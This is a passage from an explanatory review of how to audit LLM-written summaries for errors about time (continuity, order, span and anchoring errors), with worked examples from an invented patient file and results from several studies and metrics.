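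The high agreement is also less reassuring because most of the statements in these summaries were correct and easy to accept. When at least one of the three clinicians judged a statement unsupported, all three agreed only about a third of the time. A checker could match the consensus very often and still be unreliable on the statements that matter most.

### Sustained problems in one day of readings

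*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* compares two entailment checkers with a direct count of events that a summary should mention. The data come from devices in the homes of people with dementia. Models summarized 100 days of readings, each day from one patient. If a vital sign stayed outside its normal range for at least 30 minutes, the summary was supposed to report it.

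| Input | Model | Sustained problems reported | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings as text | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Readings as text | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Readings as text | Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Readings as text | Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Statistics | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Statistics | Llama 3 8B | 40% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
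| Statistics | Gemma 3 12B | 20% | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 27B | 60% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Graphs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reported every sustained problem but had the lowest AlignScore and the second-lowest SummaC score. Someone choosing a system by those scores would probably have picked one that reported none of them.

The 100% result is much weaker than it sounds because it may rest on only five cases. The paper doesn't give the number of sustained problems in the 100 days, but every result is a multiple of 20%, as one would expect if there were five. In that case, finding all of them would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 57%.

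The comparison also doesn't show that graphs work better than text, because only Gemini received graphs. The prompts also differed. Those for statistics and graphs included the normal ranges and an instruction to find problems that lasted more than 30 minutes, while the prompt for raw readings included neither. The prompt for graphs also required set phrases such as "Abnormally High", and the scoring program searched for the name of a vital sign together with similar wording.

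That rule doesn't require a summary to give the right duration or time of day. In one case, a patient's blood pressure reached 188 at 14:36 and was still very high at 17:55. The summary reported a peak of 150 and a problem lasting from 13:00 to 13:30. It mentioned high blood pressure, so it would satisfy the rule despite its span and anchoring errors.

The low scores from SummaC and AlignScore partly reflect what these checkers measure. They test whether the source supports what a summary contains, so a summary that leaves out a dangerous episode can still score well. The researchers also used data tables as the source, but these checkers work mainly on prose. Although the results are good evidence that a high score doesn't mean a summary has reported the important events, they are weak evidence about whether the checkers would detect a wrong time.

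### Whether the search for evidence respects order

A checker that searches a long file also depends on finding the right passages. This is difficult when an event happens more than once. The invented patient restarted the drug in 2014, divorced in 2016 and restarted the drug in 2018. To check "restarted the drug after the divorce", the checker needs the 2018 note. If it finds only the 2014 note, this true sentence will look false.

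In *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?*, Eirew, Avisar and colleagues (2026) tested whether search programs take the order of events into account. They wrote lists of about six events, such as heavy rain followed by landslides and then the loss of a bridge, and searched 6,079 disaster reports for each list. A report counted as a match if it supported every event and didn't contradict their order.

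The modern programs, which search by meaning, did no better at this than BM25, an older method that matches words and ignores their order. BM25 put 77% of the matching reports in its top 50 results, and the best of the modern programs put 65% there. The researchers also tried a second group of programs, which rerank the results of a first search. Instructing the best of these to pay attention to the order of events lowered its score from 0.69 to 0.65. (The score is 1 if the first result is a match, 1/2 if the first match comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, averaged over all the searches.)

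Building order into the method worked better. A language model first sorted each report's sentences by when the events happened. A program then paired each event on the list with a sentence, and could only move forward in time from one event to the next. This scored 0.70, compared with 0.55 when the program could pair them in any order. With a different model for comparing sentences, the scores were 0.65 and 0.46.

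These reports average only 500 words and mostly describe events in order. Skipping the sorting step lowered the best score only from 0.70 to 0.67. Sorting would probably matter more in a medical file, where a note from 2016 may describe a treatment from 2009.

The same study also ran a small test with planted errors, and GPT-5.2 did much better on it than on the novels. The researchers reordered the events in 25 of the lists and had GPT-5.2 recheck 70 pairs of lists and reports that it had previously accepted as matches. It rejected 86% of them. In most of the others, the report left the order unclear, so accepting the new order may have been correct.

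GPT-5.2 found only 36% of the ordering errors in *LongNovel*. Any of three differences between the tasks could explain its better result on the disaster reports. The reports are far shorter than the novels, each list has only a few events, and the prompt included instructions to write out a timeline of the report, find evidence for each event, and then compare the order. Neither study tested these differences separately.

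## How to audit a summary for errors about time

None of these studies counted all four types of error about time, but an evaluator can do so by combining published methods for annotating events, scoring timelines and testing comprehension. This combination is not an established standard, and it needs a trial on a few summaries before anyone relies on its numbers.

1. List every claim about time that the summary states or implies.
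2. Find every mention of the same events in the source.
3. Record each episode separately, with the earliest and latest dates the source allows for its start and end.
4. Compare each claim with these records and label it supported, contradicted or undetermined.
5. Have a second person label a sample of the claims independently.
6. Calculate how often each type of error occurs, and how large the errors are.

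The evaluator should settle the rules, such as how long a break ends a course of treatment, before seeing any results. Someone who chose that limit afterwards could pick one that raised or lowered the error rate. Sakhawat and colleagues fixed the prompt, the scoring program, the main measure and seven hypotheses before they queried any model.

### Listing the claims

Suppose a model summarizes the invented patient's file like this:

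> The patient took the drug from 2009 to 2019. After a divorce in March 2016, the patient lost a job and was out of work for two years.

| Claim | What the source shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| First took the drug in 2009 | March 2009 | Supported |
| Last took the drug in 2019 | June 2019 | Supported |
| Took it throughout that time | Three courses, with gaps of 52 and 54 months | Contradicted |
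| Divorced in March 2016 | 2016, with no month | Undetermined |
| Divorced before losing the job | Job loss in 2012, divorce in 2016 | Contradicted |
| Was out of work for 24 months | 14 months | Contradicted |

"Undetermined" means that the source neither confirms the claim nor rules it out. If a summary says a divorce came in March and the source leaves the month open, the claim is unfaithful even if the divorce did come in March. Separate totals for contradicted and undetermined claims let readers see how many claims are definitely wrong.

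Implied claims, such as the order suggested by "The patient got divorced and lost a job", also need a separate total. Mixing them with plainly stated claims makes the error rate depend on how readily the evaluator infers unstated claims.

One false claim can imply others. The first sentence of the summary also implies that the job loss, the months out of work and the divorce happened during treatment, but the evaluator should count one error, not four.

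Events that the summary leaves out don't belong on the list. Zhang and colleagues told the reviewers who checked their prose summaries not to penalize omissions.

### Matching events and recording episodes

The evaluator next looks for every mention of each event in the source, not only the passage that most resembles the summary. For each mention, the evaluator records the exact words, the date of the note, and whether the words were copied from an older note, since a copied line isn't new evidence.

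Exact quotations also make some mistakes easy to catch. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) built a system that calculates legal deadlines from court judgments. They linked every fact in their answer key to a quotation and used a script to confirm that each quotation appeared in the judgment.

When something happens more than once, an evaluator can match an event in the summary to the wrong occurrence in the source. Suppose a patient restarted a drug in 2014 and again in 2018, and a correct summary reads, "The patient lost a job, restarted the drug and got divorced," referring to the 2014 restart. An evaluator who matches it to the 2018 restart will mistakenly conclude that the summary has the last two events in the wrong order.

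In *Narrative Consolidation*, Finger, Cortes and colleagues (2025) merged the four Gospels' accounts of Holy Week into one story. To match sentences to events, they had an existing chronology that divided the week into 169 events and listed which Gospels describe each one. Nobody has made such an index for a patient's file, so the evaluator has to build one. A program that matches sentences to events is a doubtful substitute. The results of Finger and colleagues' program depended on which Gospel's version of an event a text used, and they relied on it for only one of their systems.

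The next step is to turn the matched mentions into episodes. *Overview of the TAC2013 Knowledge Base Population Evaluation* (Surdeanu, 2013) describes a format that allows for uncertain dates. Programs in a competition gave four dates to show when each fact about a person or organization, such as a marriage or a job, was true, with a dash where the text set no limit.

For example, suppose notes from November 2018 and February 2019 both list the patient's drug, but no note records when this course began or ended:

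| Earliest start | Latest start | Earliest end | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | November 2018 | February 2019 | – |

This record contradicts a summary that has the course starting in January 2019. It leaves a start in October 2018 undetermined.

Four dates are easy to get wrong. Surdeanu dropped 67 of the competition's 273 questions because their reference dates were impossible, such as an earliest start after the latest start. A script can check for impossible dates while the evaluator works. Disagreements are also likely, since the human annotators scored only 68.8% on the task (the best program scored 33.1%).

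Surdeanu lists recurring events as a limitation, because four dates can describe only one interval. An audit can handle recurring events by giving each episode its own four dates, so the invented patient's treatment needs three sets of dates.

The evaluator also needs evidence before counting a period as a gap in treatment. If a file doesn't mention a drug for two years, the patient may have stopped taking it, the doctors may not have recorded the drug, or pages may be missing. A note that the patient stopped, or a complete medication list without the drug, is evidence of a gap. "Restarted the drug" shows that there was a gap but not how long it lasted. Without such evidence, the evaluator should label the months undetermined.

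### The size of a continuity error

Once a gap exceeds the limit, a simple count treats four months the same as four years. A measure of size is the share of the claimed period that the source supports:

> supported share = months in the claimed period when the source shows the treatment under way ÷ all months in the claimed period

The most favorable reading of "from 2009 to 2019" is March 2009 to June 2019, which is 124 months. The source supports 18 of those months, or about 15%. An accurate description of one course scores 100%. The calculation resembles "proportion of days covered", a common measure of whether patients keep taking a prescribed drug.

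If the file has no records for 2010 and 2011, the source supports 18 months, contradicts 82 and leaves 24 undetermined. The true share could be from 15% to 34%, and the evaluator should report that range instead of treating the two missing years as a gap.

A low share indicates a continuity error only if the claimed period also contains a real gap between two episodes. "Took the drug from March to December 2009" has a share of 60% only because it ends the first course four months late, which is a span error.

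If a summary gives a duration without dates, the evaluator can look for the stretch of the record of that length that best supports the claim. If a summary says a patient "took the drug for 18 months", but no 18-month stretch of the record contains more than nine months of treatment, the record supports at most 50% of the claimed duration.

### The size of span and anchoring errors

The simplest way to measure an error in duration is to divide the stated duration by the true one. If a summary says a patient was out of work for two years when the true figure is 14 months, the ratio is 24/14, or about 1.7.

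The average of these ratios can understate the error. If a summary doubles the length of one period and halves the length of another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25, although both lengths are wrong by a factor of two. The evaluator can avoid this by inverting every ratio below 1 and reporting the median.

Some differences come from rounding or counting. "About a year" is a fair description of 14 months in many contexts, and March to August is six months if both months count in full but five if the evaluator subtracts 3 from 8. Under British law, a three-month period "beginning with" a date ends one day before the same date three months later. Zhyrko and colleagues keep each period in the source's units because three months isn't a fixed number of days.

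A summary can also get the length of a period right but its dates wrong. If the source says someone was out of work from February 2012 to April 2013, a summary that says "out of work from February 2014 to April 2015" has the right length, 14 months, but is two years late. Start and end dates therefore need to be checked separately from length.

Surdeanu's scoring formula works for these dates and for the dates of single events. A date that is wrong by *d* years scores 1/(1 + *d*), and a fact's score is the average over its four dates. A summary that puts the patient's 2016 divorce in 2015 scores 0.5, and one that puts it in 2006 scores 0.09. The formula in *DTELS*, which was designed for news, gives almost no credit in either case. Surdeanu's formula barely penalizes unsupported precision, such as "March 2016" when the record gives only the year, so the evaluator has to count such dates separately.

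### Kendall's tau for order

Kendall's tau compares two orderings of the same events. It is the number of pairs in the same order, minus the number of inverted pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Take five events from the invented record, in their true order: the first course of the drug, the job loss, the second course, the divorce and the third course. Suppose a summary swaps the job loss and the divorce. Five events form ten pairs, and the swap inverts three of them:

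- The job loss and the divorce
- The job loss and the second course
- The second course and the divorce

Tau is therefore (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering*, Lapata proposed tau for scoring the order of information in computer-written text, and showed that it correlates with human ratings and reading times. This is evidence that tau reflects how easy a text is to follow. Whether it also reflects how faithful the order is to the source depends on the reference order.

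Tau can reveal errors in the order of events that word overlap misses. Finger and colleagues gave one program all four Gospels without a chronology, and its text had a tau of 0.32, which means that about a third of the pairs of events were out of order. Another program followed the chronology and picked a Gospel at random for each event, so its tau was 1 by design. The first program scored 0.887 on single-word overlap with the reference text, and the second scored 0.889.

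For summaries, tau should compare the order in which the summary places events, not the order of its sentences. Otherwise, a clearly marked flashback lowers the score. Tau should also skip pairs of events whose order the source doesn't establish.

A swap lowers tau less in a long summary. Among 20 events, a similar swap inverts only three of 190 pairs and leaves tau at 0.97, so the number of inverted pairs is worth reporting as well. In a short summary, one wrong match can lower tau a lot. If the evaluator matches "restarted the drug" to 2018 instead of 2014 in the correct three-event summary above, tau falls from 1 to 0.33.

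### The temporal awareness score

Tau works for events in a single sequence. *Temporal Evaluation* (UzZaman and Allen, 2011) describes a more general score that handles other relations, such as one event happening during another. They designed it for programs that extract relations from text, and it credits a relation that follows from the reference even if the reference doesn't list it.

Suppose the list of relations from the patient's file has two entries:

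- The job loss came before the second course.
- The second course came before the divorce.

Suppose a summary includes the sentence "The patient lost a job and later got divorced," but the list of time relations used to check it doesn't include the job loss coming before the divorce. A program that looked only for exact matches would mark the sentence wrong. UzZaman and Allen first work out the closure, which is everything that follows from the listed relations, and in this case it includes that order of events.

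Precision is the share of the summary's relations that are in the closure of the source's relations. Recall is the share of the source's relations that are in the closure of the summary's. The F1 score combines them.

| Relations in the summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss before second course, second course before divorce | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 |
| Job loss before divorce | 1/1 | 0/2 | 0 |
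| Divorce before job loss | 0/1 | 0/2 | 0 |

The second summary is entirely faithful, but it has the same F1 as the third, which is false. The second summary's recall is zero because it leaves out the second course of the drug, and with it both relations on the list. Precision is the right measure of a summary's faithfulness, because a summary has to leave out most of the relations in a text. Penalizing omissions makes sense for a program that must find every relation, but for a summary, recall is useful only if the evaluator has decided in advance which relations the reader needs.

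*SemEval-2013 Task 1* (UzZaman, Llorens and colleagues, 2013) used this score for a competition but removed redundant relations before counting. In the five-event summary with the swap, the order of all ten pairs follows from four relations, each placing one event before the next. The source supports two of these four, so precision is 0.5. Counting all ten pairs would give 0.7, because seven are in the right order. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which relations the evaluator counted.

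Precision has weaknesses as a measure of summaries. It treats undetermined claims like contradicted ones, since neither follows from the source. A summary with a single safe claim can score 1, so the number of claims should accompany the score. The score also depends on an accurate record of the source, which must keep the patient's three courses separate.

### Testing a summary with questions

Another approach is to test what someone would learn from the summary. *SemEval-2015 Task 5* (Llorens, Chambers and colleagues, 2015) describes QA TempEval, a competition that took this approach to testing programs that extract events and times. People read 28 news stories, Wikipedia articles and blog posts and wrote 294 yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a man was cited after he became a general.

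The programs annotated the documents, and the organizers used each program's annotations to answer the questions. The answer was "yes" if the relation in the question followed from the annotations, "no" if it conflicted with them and "unknown" otherwise.

Writing questions about a document takes less time than annotating it in full. It took between half an hour and two hours to write roughly ten questions for an 850-word document, and about three hours per 360 words to annotate every event, time and relation in a Spanish corpus. Llorens and colleagues caution that the comparison is approximate.

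The best program answered 62% of the questions and got 30% of all the questions right. We can't infer much about current models from programs from 2015, but the reasons those programs failed are still relevant to an audit. For about 35% of the questions on the news and Wikipedia texts, every program failed because none had found one of the events or dates involved. The winning team's program answered 89 questions correctly when it linked different mentions of the same event, and 51 when it didn't. An evaluator who rushes the matching step will probably have similar trouble.

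To adapt the method, one person could write questions from the source, and another, who has seen only the summary, could answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Here are three questions about the invented patient:

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the patient lose the job before getting divorced? | Yes | No |
| Was the patient taking the drug when they lost the job? | No | Yes |
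| Did the patient take the drug throughout 2015? | No | Yes |

QA TempEval ranked programs by the share of all questions they answered correctly, so every "unknown" lowered a program's rank. An audit should instead use the share of answered questions that are correct, and count "can't tell" answers separately as a measure of omission. A summary that says only that the patient took the drug "in three courses between 2009 and 2019" leaves the reader unable to answer the second question, but it doesn't mislead them.

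An audit also needs a different mix of questions from QA TempEval, where the correct answer was "yes" for 275 of the 294 questions. Someone misled by a continuity error answers "yes" too often, so the audit needs plenty of questions whose correct answer is "no". It should report the two groups separately, because a "no" can be easier to get right. To answer "yes" to "Was it before?", the program has to find that exact relation, but any of the 12 other relations will lead it to answer "no".

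Questions catch implications without any debate about whether the summary really contains a claim, but they cover only what the question writer notices. For example, there will be no question about the patient being off the drug in 2015 if the writer misses that fact.

### Checking the auditors

UzZaman, Llorens and colleagues had at least two experts annotate every file independently and another expert settle the differences. Agreement (F1) was 0.87 both for finding events and for finding time expressions. For a long medical file, having two people label everything may take too much work, but a second person can at least label a random sample of claims without seeing the first person's labels.

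When errors are rare, overall agreement is a poor measure of whether two people find the same ones. Suppose they check 200 claims and each marks ten as errors, but only six claims are marked by both. They agree on 192 of the 200 claims, or 96%, but disagree on eight of the 14 that either marked. Positive agreement, which ignores the claims that both accepted, is (2 × 6)/(10 + 10), or 60%.

Zhang and colleagues similarly found that their LLM judge agreed with the human reviewers of the hospital timelines much more on correct statements (agreement of 0.986) than on errors (0.669).

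People checking a summary should not start from a model's answers. Some of the experts in the 2013 competition worked from the suggestions of a program called TIPSem, which then scored 42.4 on the full task, compared with 31.0 for the best entrant. TIPSem may have been better, but the experts may also have left some of its mistakes uncorrected. The organizers listed its result separately for fairness.

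Two people can also agree because both missed the same error. Planted errors can show how often this happens. The prompt for order errors in *LongNovel* could supply some order errors, since it has the model record the original order along with the swap. For continuity errors, the evaluator can replace a list of separate courses with "from 2009 to 2019". If the auditors find 16 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing some real ones too.

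### How many claims to check

If an audit finds 10 errors in 200 claims, the observed error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%.

That interval assumes the claims are independent, but claims in the same summary often depend on the same date. If the 200 claims came from 20 summaries with ten claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same summary was 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 71 independent claims. The interval would then run from about 2% to 13%.

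Sakhawat and colleagues dealt with this problem by resampling whole passages. For an audit, the method would work like this:

1. Draw summaries at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Calculate the error rate from all the claims in the summaries drawn.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The evaluator must also decide whether to give long summaries more weight. In the test by Sakhawat and colleagues, DeepSeek's model answered 60% of all pairs but 85% of the pairs in an average passage, because 33 long passages contained about 40% of the pairs. An audit could report both averages.

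#### Counting the opportunities

Each type of error needs its own denominator, the number of times the summary could have made that error. For example, a summary can merge separate episodes only if it mentions something that stopped and restarted.

| Error | What to count |
|---|---|
| Continuity error | Each treatment, job or other state in the summary that the source records in two or more episodes |
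| Order error | Each pair of events whose order the summary states or implies |
| Span error | Each length, start or end that the summary gives for a period |
| Anchoring error | Each single event that the summary attaches to a date, visit or period |

Suppose an evaluator checks 100 summaries, and only 12 of them mention an interrupted treatment. Three of the 12 present it as continuous. This error appears in 3% of all the summaries but in 25% of the 12 where it could occur, and someone with an interrupted treatment needs the second figure. That figure is also very uncertain, with an interval from about 9% to 53%. Even with no errors, 12 summaries would be too few to rule out a true rate of 20%.

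A random sample of files may be an inefficient way to study continuity errors. It is better to select files that cover several years and contain many repeated events, such as drugs that patients stopped and restarted, second marriages, or jobs that people left and returned to. The resulting error rate applies only to files like these. An estimate for all files would require a random sample or proper weighting of the selected files.

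An LLM judge could help decide which summaries to read first. Zhang and colleagues' judge reported far too many errors in the prose summaries, but it ranked the summaries by number of errors much as the reviewers did, with a correlation of 0.77. The reviewers started from the judge's list of errors, so this is weaker evidence than a correlation with independent reviews would be. Any sample still has to include summaries that the judge passed.

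### What a program can do

An evaluator with thousands of summaries will want to automate the work. A program can easily compare dates and calculate closure, but reading the dates from the source is much harder.

Zhyrko and colleagues used two programs to extract time relations, such as a deadline one month after an agreement takes effect, from 41 contracts. They then checked by hand every relation complete enough to calculate a date. Only one of nine from the older, rule-based program was correct, and only three of ten from a language model. The programs usually went wrong by counting from the wrong event, and almost never in the arithmetic.

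Even a program that labels 90% of claims correctly could distort an audit. Suppose 10 of 200 claims in a set of summaries are wrong, and the program is equally accurate on correct and wrong claims. It will find nine of the ten errors, but it will also flag 19 of the 190 correct claims. The audit will report an error rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%, and about two-thirds of the claims it reports as errors will be correct.

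One remedy is to let the program return no answer. Zhyrko and colleagues' deadline calculator does this when it can't determine which event starts the period, and it reports the reason. They tested it on 427 variants of real employment cases, which they made by moving the date of dismissal. Where both the calculator and a language model working alone gave an answer, the calculator was right 90.2% of the time and the model 61.2%. But the calculator gave no answer in a third of the cases. With those counted as errors, the calculator scored 60.4% and the model 64.6%.

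An automated audit could pass the declined cases to a person. It should not label them undetermined, because the source may be clear to a human reader.

If a language model does the labeling, the evaluator should also have it write down the dates it used. In a test on seven real rulings, Zhyrko and colleagues found that 6 of 21 answers from three GPT models contradicted the models' own calculations, each time by accepting a late claim as on time. A short script that compares the written dates would catch this kind of mistake, but not a date the model misread.

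## Why the errors occur and what they show about faithfulness

Suppose a model reads the invented patient's file and writes, "The patient took the drug from 2009 to 2019." The sentence is wrong, but we can't tell from it how the model came to write it. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What happened in this case | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
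| The model never recovered the timeline | It didn't connect the stop in 2009 with the restart in 2014 | It also gets direct questions about the gap wrong |
| The model recovered the timeline but lost it in writing | It could have listed three courses but shortened them to one date range | It answers the questions correctly, and shorter summaries contain more errors |
| The model filled a gap with what usually happens | It assumed that someone on a drug in both 2009 and 2014 took it in between | Errors are most common when the true history is unusual |
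| The source was unclear, and the model picked one reading | No note recorded the stop in 2009 | Errors occur where careful human readers would answer "can't tell" |

These explanations can overlap. For example, a model that finds nothing in the file about 2011 may fill the gap with what usually happens.

### Whether models recover the timeline

Models keep track of where things are in a long text. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama 3.1 models by giving them the whole of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, followed by pairs of 50-word passages from it, and asking which passage came first. Their accuracy was close to chance when the passages were near each other and at least 70% when they were far apart. People who had recently finished the book showed the same pattern.

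The models did about as well when the researchers destroyed the plot by shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences, so the models were probably not working out the order from the story. The researchers traced the ability to an internal signal for position in the text, which one small component of the model retrieves when a passage appears again.

However, the order in which a text mentions events can differ from the order in which they happened. In a medical file sorted by date, the two mostly match. But if a note from 2016 describes treatment in 2009, a model that relied on position in the text would place the treatment too late.

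#### Training on the order of events

If misreading causes the errors, teaching a model to read timelines should improve its summaries. Song, Akhter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal reasoning for timeline summarisation in social media*. The model summarised changes in people's mental health from posts on TalkLife, a peer-support network.

1. The researchers turned 30 news articles into 19,614 questions about the order of events and trained a "teacher" model, LLaMA-3, to answer them.
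2. A smaller "student" model, Phi-3-mini, learned to imitate the teacher's internal activity and outputs. At the same time, it learned to summarize timelines from Wikipedia.
3. The student summarized 30 people's posts, and the researchers scored how consistent the summaries were with the posts.

| Preparation of the student model | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| Teacher trained on the order of events | 0.424 |
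| Teacher trained on summarizing timelines instead | 0.330 |
| Teacher with no extra training | 0.332 |
| No teacher, one worked example in the prompt | 0.412 |
| No teacher, trained directly on order and summarizing | 0.238 |
| No teacher, trained directly on order only | 0.141 |

The first three rows are the fairest comparison because only the teacher's training differs. Learning about order helped, but a single worked example did almost as well, which suggests that the main problem isn't an inability to understand time. The last row shows that training on order can also make results worse, perhaps because a model trained only to give short answers about pairs of events gets worse at writing summaries.

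The score covers every kind of inconsistency, so it doesn't show whether errors about time became rarer. Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated how useful the summaries were for understanding changes over time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Phi scored 2.97 both without training and after learning from another copy of Phi that had trained on order. The model taught by LLaMA scored 3.47, barely above the 3.42 for LLaMA with no extra training. If learning about order had mainly improved the handling of time, this rating should have risen more.

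#### Training on records that span years

*TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models on 5,000 questions and answers about patients' medical records, which covered several years. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions and answers and gave the dates of the visits that supported each answer. The study then tested the models on two sets of instructions. Clinicians wrote MedAlign, whose records span 10.7 years on average, and a model wrote TIMER-Bench, whose records average about 3.5 years. An LLM judge marked the models' answers.

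| Model | MedAlign, before and after training | TIMER-Bench, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% → 53.5% correct | 58.0% → 64.7% correct |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4% → 60.4% correct | 67.4% → 69.2% correct |

Each score has a margin of about five points either way, so the gains for Llama are only suggestive and the gains for Qwen could easily be chance. A direct comparison gives stronger evidence that training helped Llama. When the judge compared answers from the untrained and trained versions, it preferred the trained version more often, by 24 percentage points on MedAlign and 18 on TIMER-Bench.

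Llama improved little after training on ordinary medical questions and answers, scoring 45.9% on MedAlign and 59.5% on TIMER-Bench. But those examples were also much shorter than TIMER's, so the benefit of TIMER's training may come from practice with long records and not from anything specific to time.

Some of the improvements clearly involved time. When asked for a patient's height at age 9, the untrained Llama made an anchoring error by giving 135.3 cm, which a doctor had recorded when the patient was 8. The trained model gave the right measurement, 139 cm. Cui and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the benefit of the training and didn't count such errors. They also tested answers to instructions, not summaries specifically.

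They also noticed that Gemini's questions about a patient's record concentrated on the earliest and latest visits and neglected the middle, which could help explain continuity errors. If a model summarized the invented patient's file the same way, the summary would include the first start and the last stop but leave out the stops and restarts between them.

### What usually happens

People usually get sick and then see a doctor. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, tested whether models stick to such expectations when a text describes the opposite. They took pairs of events from MATRES, the news corpus that orders events by when they start, and sorted them by whether the right answer agreed with each of four shortcuts. These are the results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date:

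| Shortcut | F1 when the shortcut is right | F1 when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The event mentioned first happened first | 0.858 | 0.026 |
| The tenses of the verbs indicate the order | 0.603 | 0.367 |
| The grammatical link between the events indicates the order | 0.577 | 0.286 |
| The events happened in their usual order | 0.568 | 0.547 |

The order in which the text mentioned events had a very large effect on the scores, and the order in which such events usually happen had almost none. GPT-3.5's scores in the first row are close to those of a program that always assumes the event mentioned first happened first. Following the order of the text therefore explains far more of this model's results than filling in what usually happens.

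The test of expectations was rather weak, though. The researchers estimated the usual order of events by counting how often it appeared in the corpus's training articles, and a few hundred news stories are a poor guide to what a model has learned from a large part of the internet. Models also differed in how much they relied on the order of telling. ChatGPT, in the same study, scored 0.376 when that order did not match the order of events. Newer models do much better, but Sakhawat and colleagues found that flashbacks still cause errors when the list of events in the prompt is also misleading. *Burn After Reading* (2025) reports a similar effect with sequences of images, where models judged statements about two events more accurately when the statement mentioned them in the order they appeared.

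#### Unfinished actions

A newer paper, *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), tested whether seven models could tell if an event had finished. The models read short stories in which, for example, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs. "Ran" means that she reached the bottom, while "was running" leaves that open. The models then judged whether "Lena downstairs" and "Lena not downstairs" were true.

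| Wording in the story | Statement | Expected answer | Models giving it | People giving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models generally treated the unfinished action as finished. de Langis and colleagues attribute this to the models relying on what is typical, since stories usually describe such actions as complete. In a medical file, the same error could turn "was tapering off the drug in August" into "stopped the drug in August", which would be a span error if the patient never finished tapering.

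The expected answers are debatable, however. Each story continues for several sentences after Lena starts running, so she may well have arrived by the end. People gave the expected answer only 61% to 71% of the time. Some of the models' answers counted as errors may be reasonable guesses about an unclear story.

### When the source leaves the time open

Before blaming a model for getting the order of events wrong, an evaluator has to know whether the source establishes that order. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) provides a useful rule for people or models labeling the order of events. They may use words like "before" and "after", or infer an order when one event logically requires another. But they should choose "too hard to tell" if they are relying on "narrative position or plausible sequence rather than explicit textual evidence".

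The order in which a text mentions events and the order in which they would plausibly happen correspond to two of the shortcuts that Fang and colleagues studied. Neither is enough to support the order of events stated in a summary.

Models often add times that the source doesn't give. Of the 608 time errors that Zhang and colleagues found in hospital timelines, 175 (29%) were dates for things that the source left undated, so more careful reading could not have recovered the dates. Such errors are partly caused by prompts that call for a time, as in the study of phone calls between hospitals. But Zhang and colleagues' system had tags for undated events, and the model still invented dates.

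When a model supplies a missing time, expectations are the most likely source, so the third and fourth explanations are hard to separate in practice. A model that reported "date unknown" would avoid both kinds of error.

### Losing time in writing

Some evidence suggests that models can recover more of a timeline than their summaries show. In the emergency department summaries, GPT-4o confused past and present less often once the prompt included examples from other patients' cases. The examples contained nothing about the new patient's history, so the information must have been available to the model in the notes. (They may have taught it how to read the notes as well as how to write the summary.)

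In Zhang and colleagues' two-stage system, the timelines contained 608 time errors, while reviewers confirmed at most 39 in the prose written from the corrected timelines. Most of the system's errors apparently arose before the writing began, though this comparison is rough. The count of 39 may be too low, and summarizing ten years in two sentences would be a harder test.

#### Merging repeated events

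Memory systems for chatbots compress much more, because they have to reduce months of conversation to notes a model can search later. Two recent systems treat repeated events in nearly opposite ways.

*CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets a model merge related events into one entry with a date range. In its example, notes on three weekly cooking classes become "2024-03-15 to 2024-03-29: Alex's Italian cooking journey". The range covers all 15 days from the first class to the last, although Alex presumably had class on only three of them. Someone who saw only the merged entry might think Alex took an intensive two-week course.

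The system keeps the three original notes, so a later search that finds them can still recover the gaps. The example illustrates the design and is not a measured error. But if a model merged the invented patient's three courses in the same way and discarded the original notes, nobody could use them to correct the resulting continuity error.

Training may also discourage the model from recording repeated events. It rewards the model for adding information that its notes don't already contain and reduces the reward for near-identical entries from different conversations. Entries that say "restarted the drug" in 2014 and 2018 are nearly identical, but the reader needs to know that it happened twice.

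One result is consistent with this concern. The full reward combines the score for new information with a score for answering questions correctly. When the researchers raised the weight on new information from 0.3 to 0.5, accuracy on questions about time fell from 55% to 38%, the largest drop for any question type. But raising this weight lowers the other, so the drop might come from less emphasis on correct answers.

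In *Structured Episodic Event Memory*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model to merge notes only if they describe the "EXACT SAME occurrence" and to keep events at different times separate. Under this rule, the patient's courses in 2009 and 2014 should remain two entries.

The same prompt lets the model combine complementary times from two notes about one event into a range. A model that mistook the two courses for one long treatment could then write "2009 to 2014" while following the instructions. The system links each entry to the original passages, so a later check could still find the mistake.

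Lu and colleagues' system answered 53% of the questions about time correctly on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, compared with 48% for a competing system, HippoRAG 2. The two systems differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this result how much the rule against merging contributed.

### Building the timeline first

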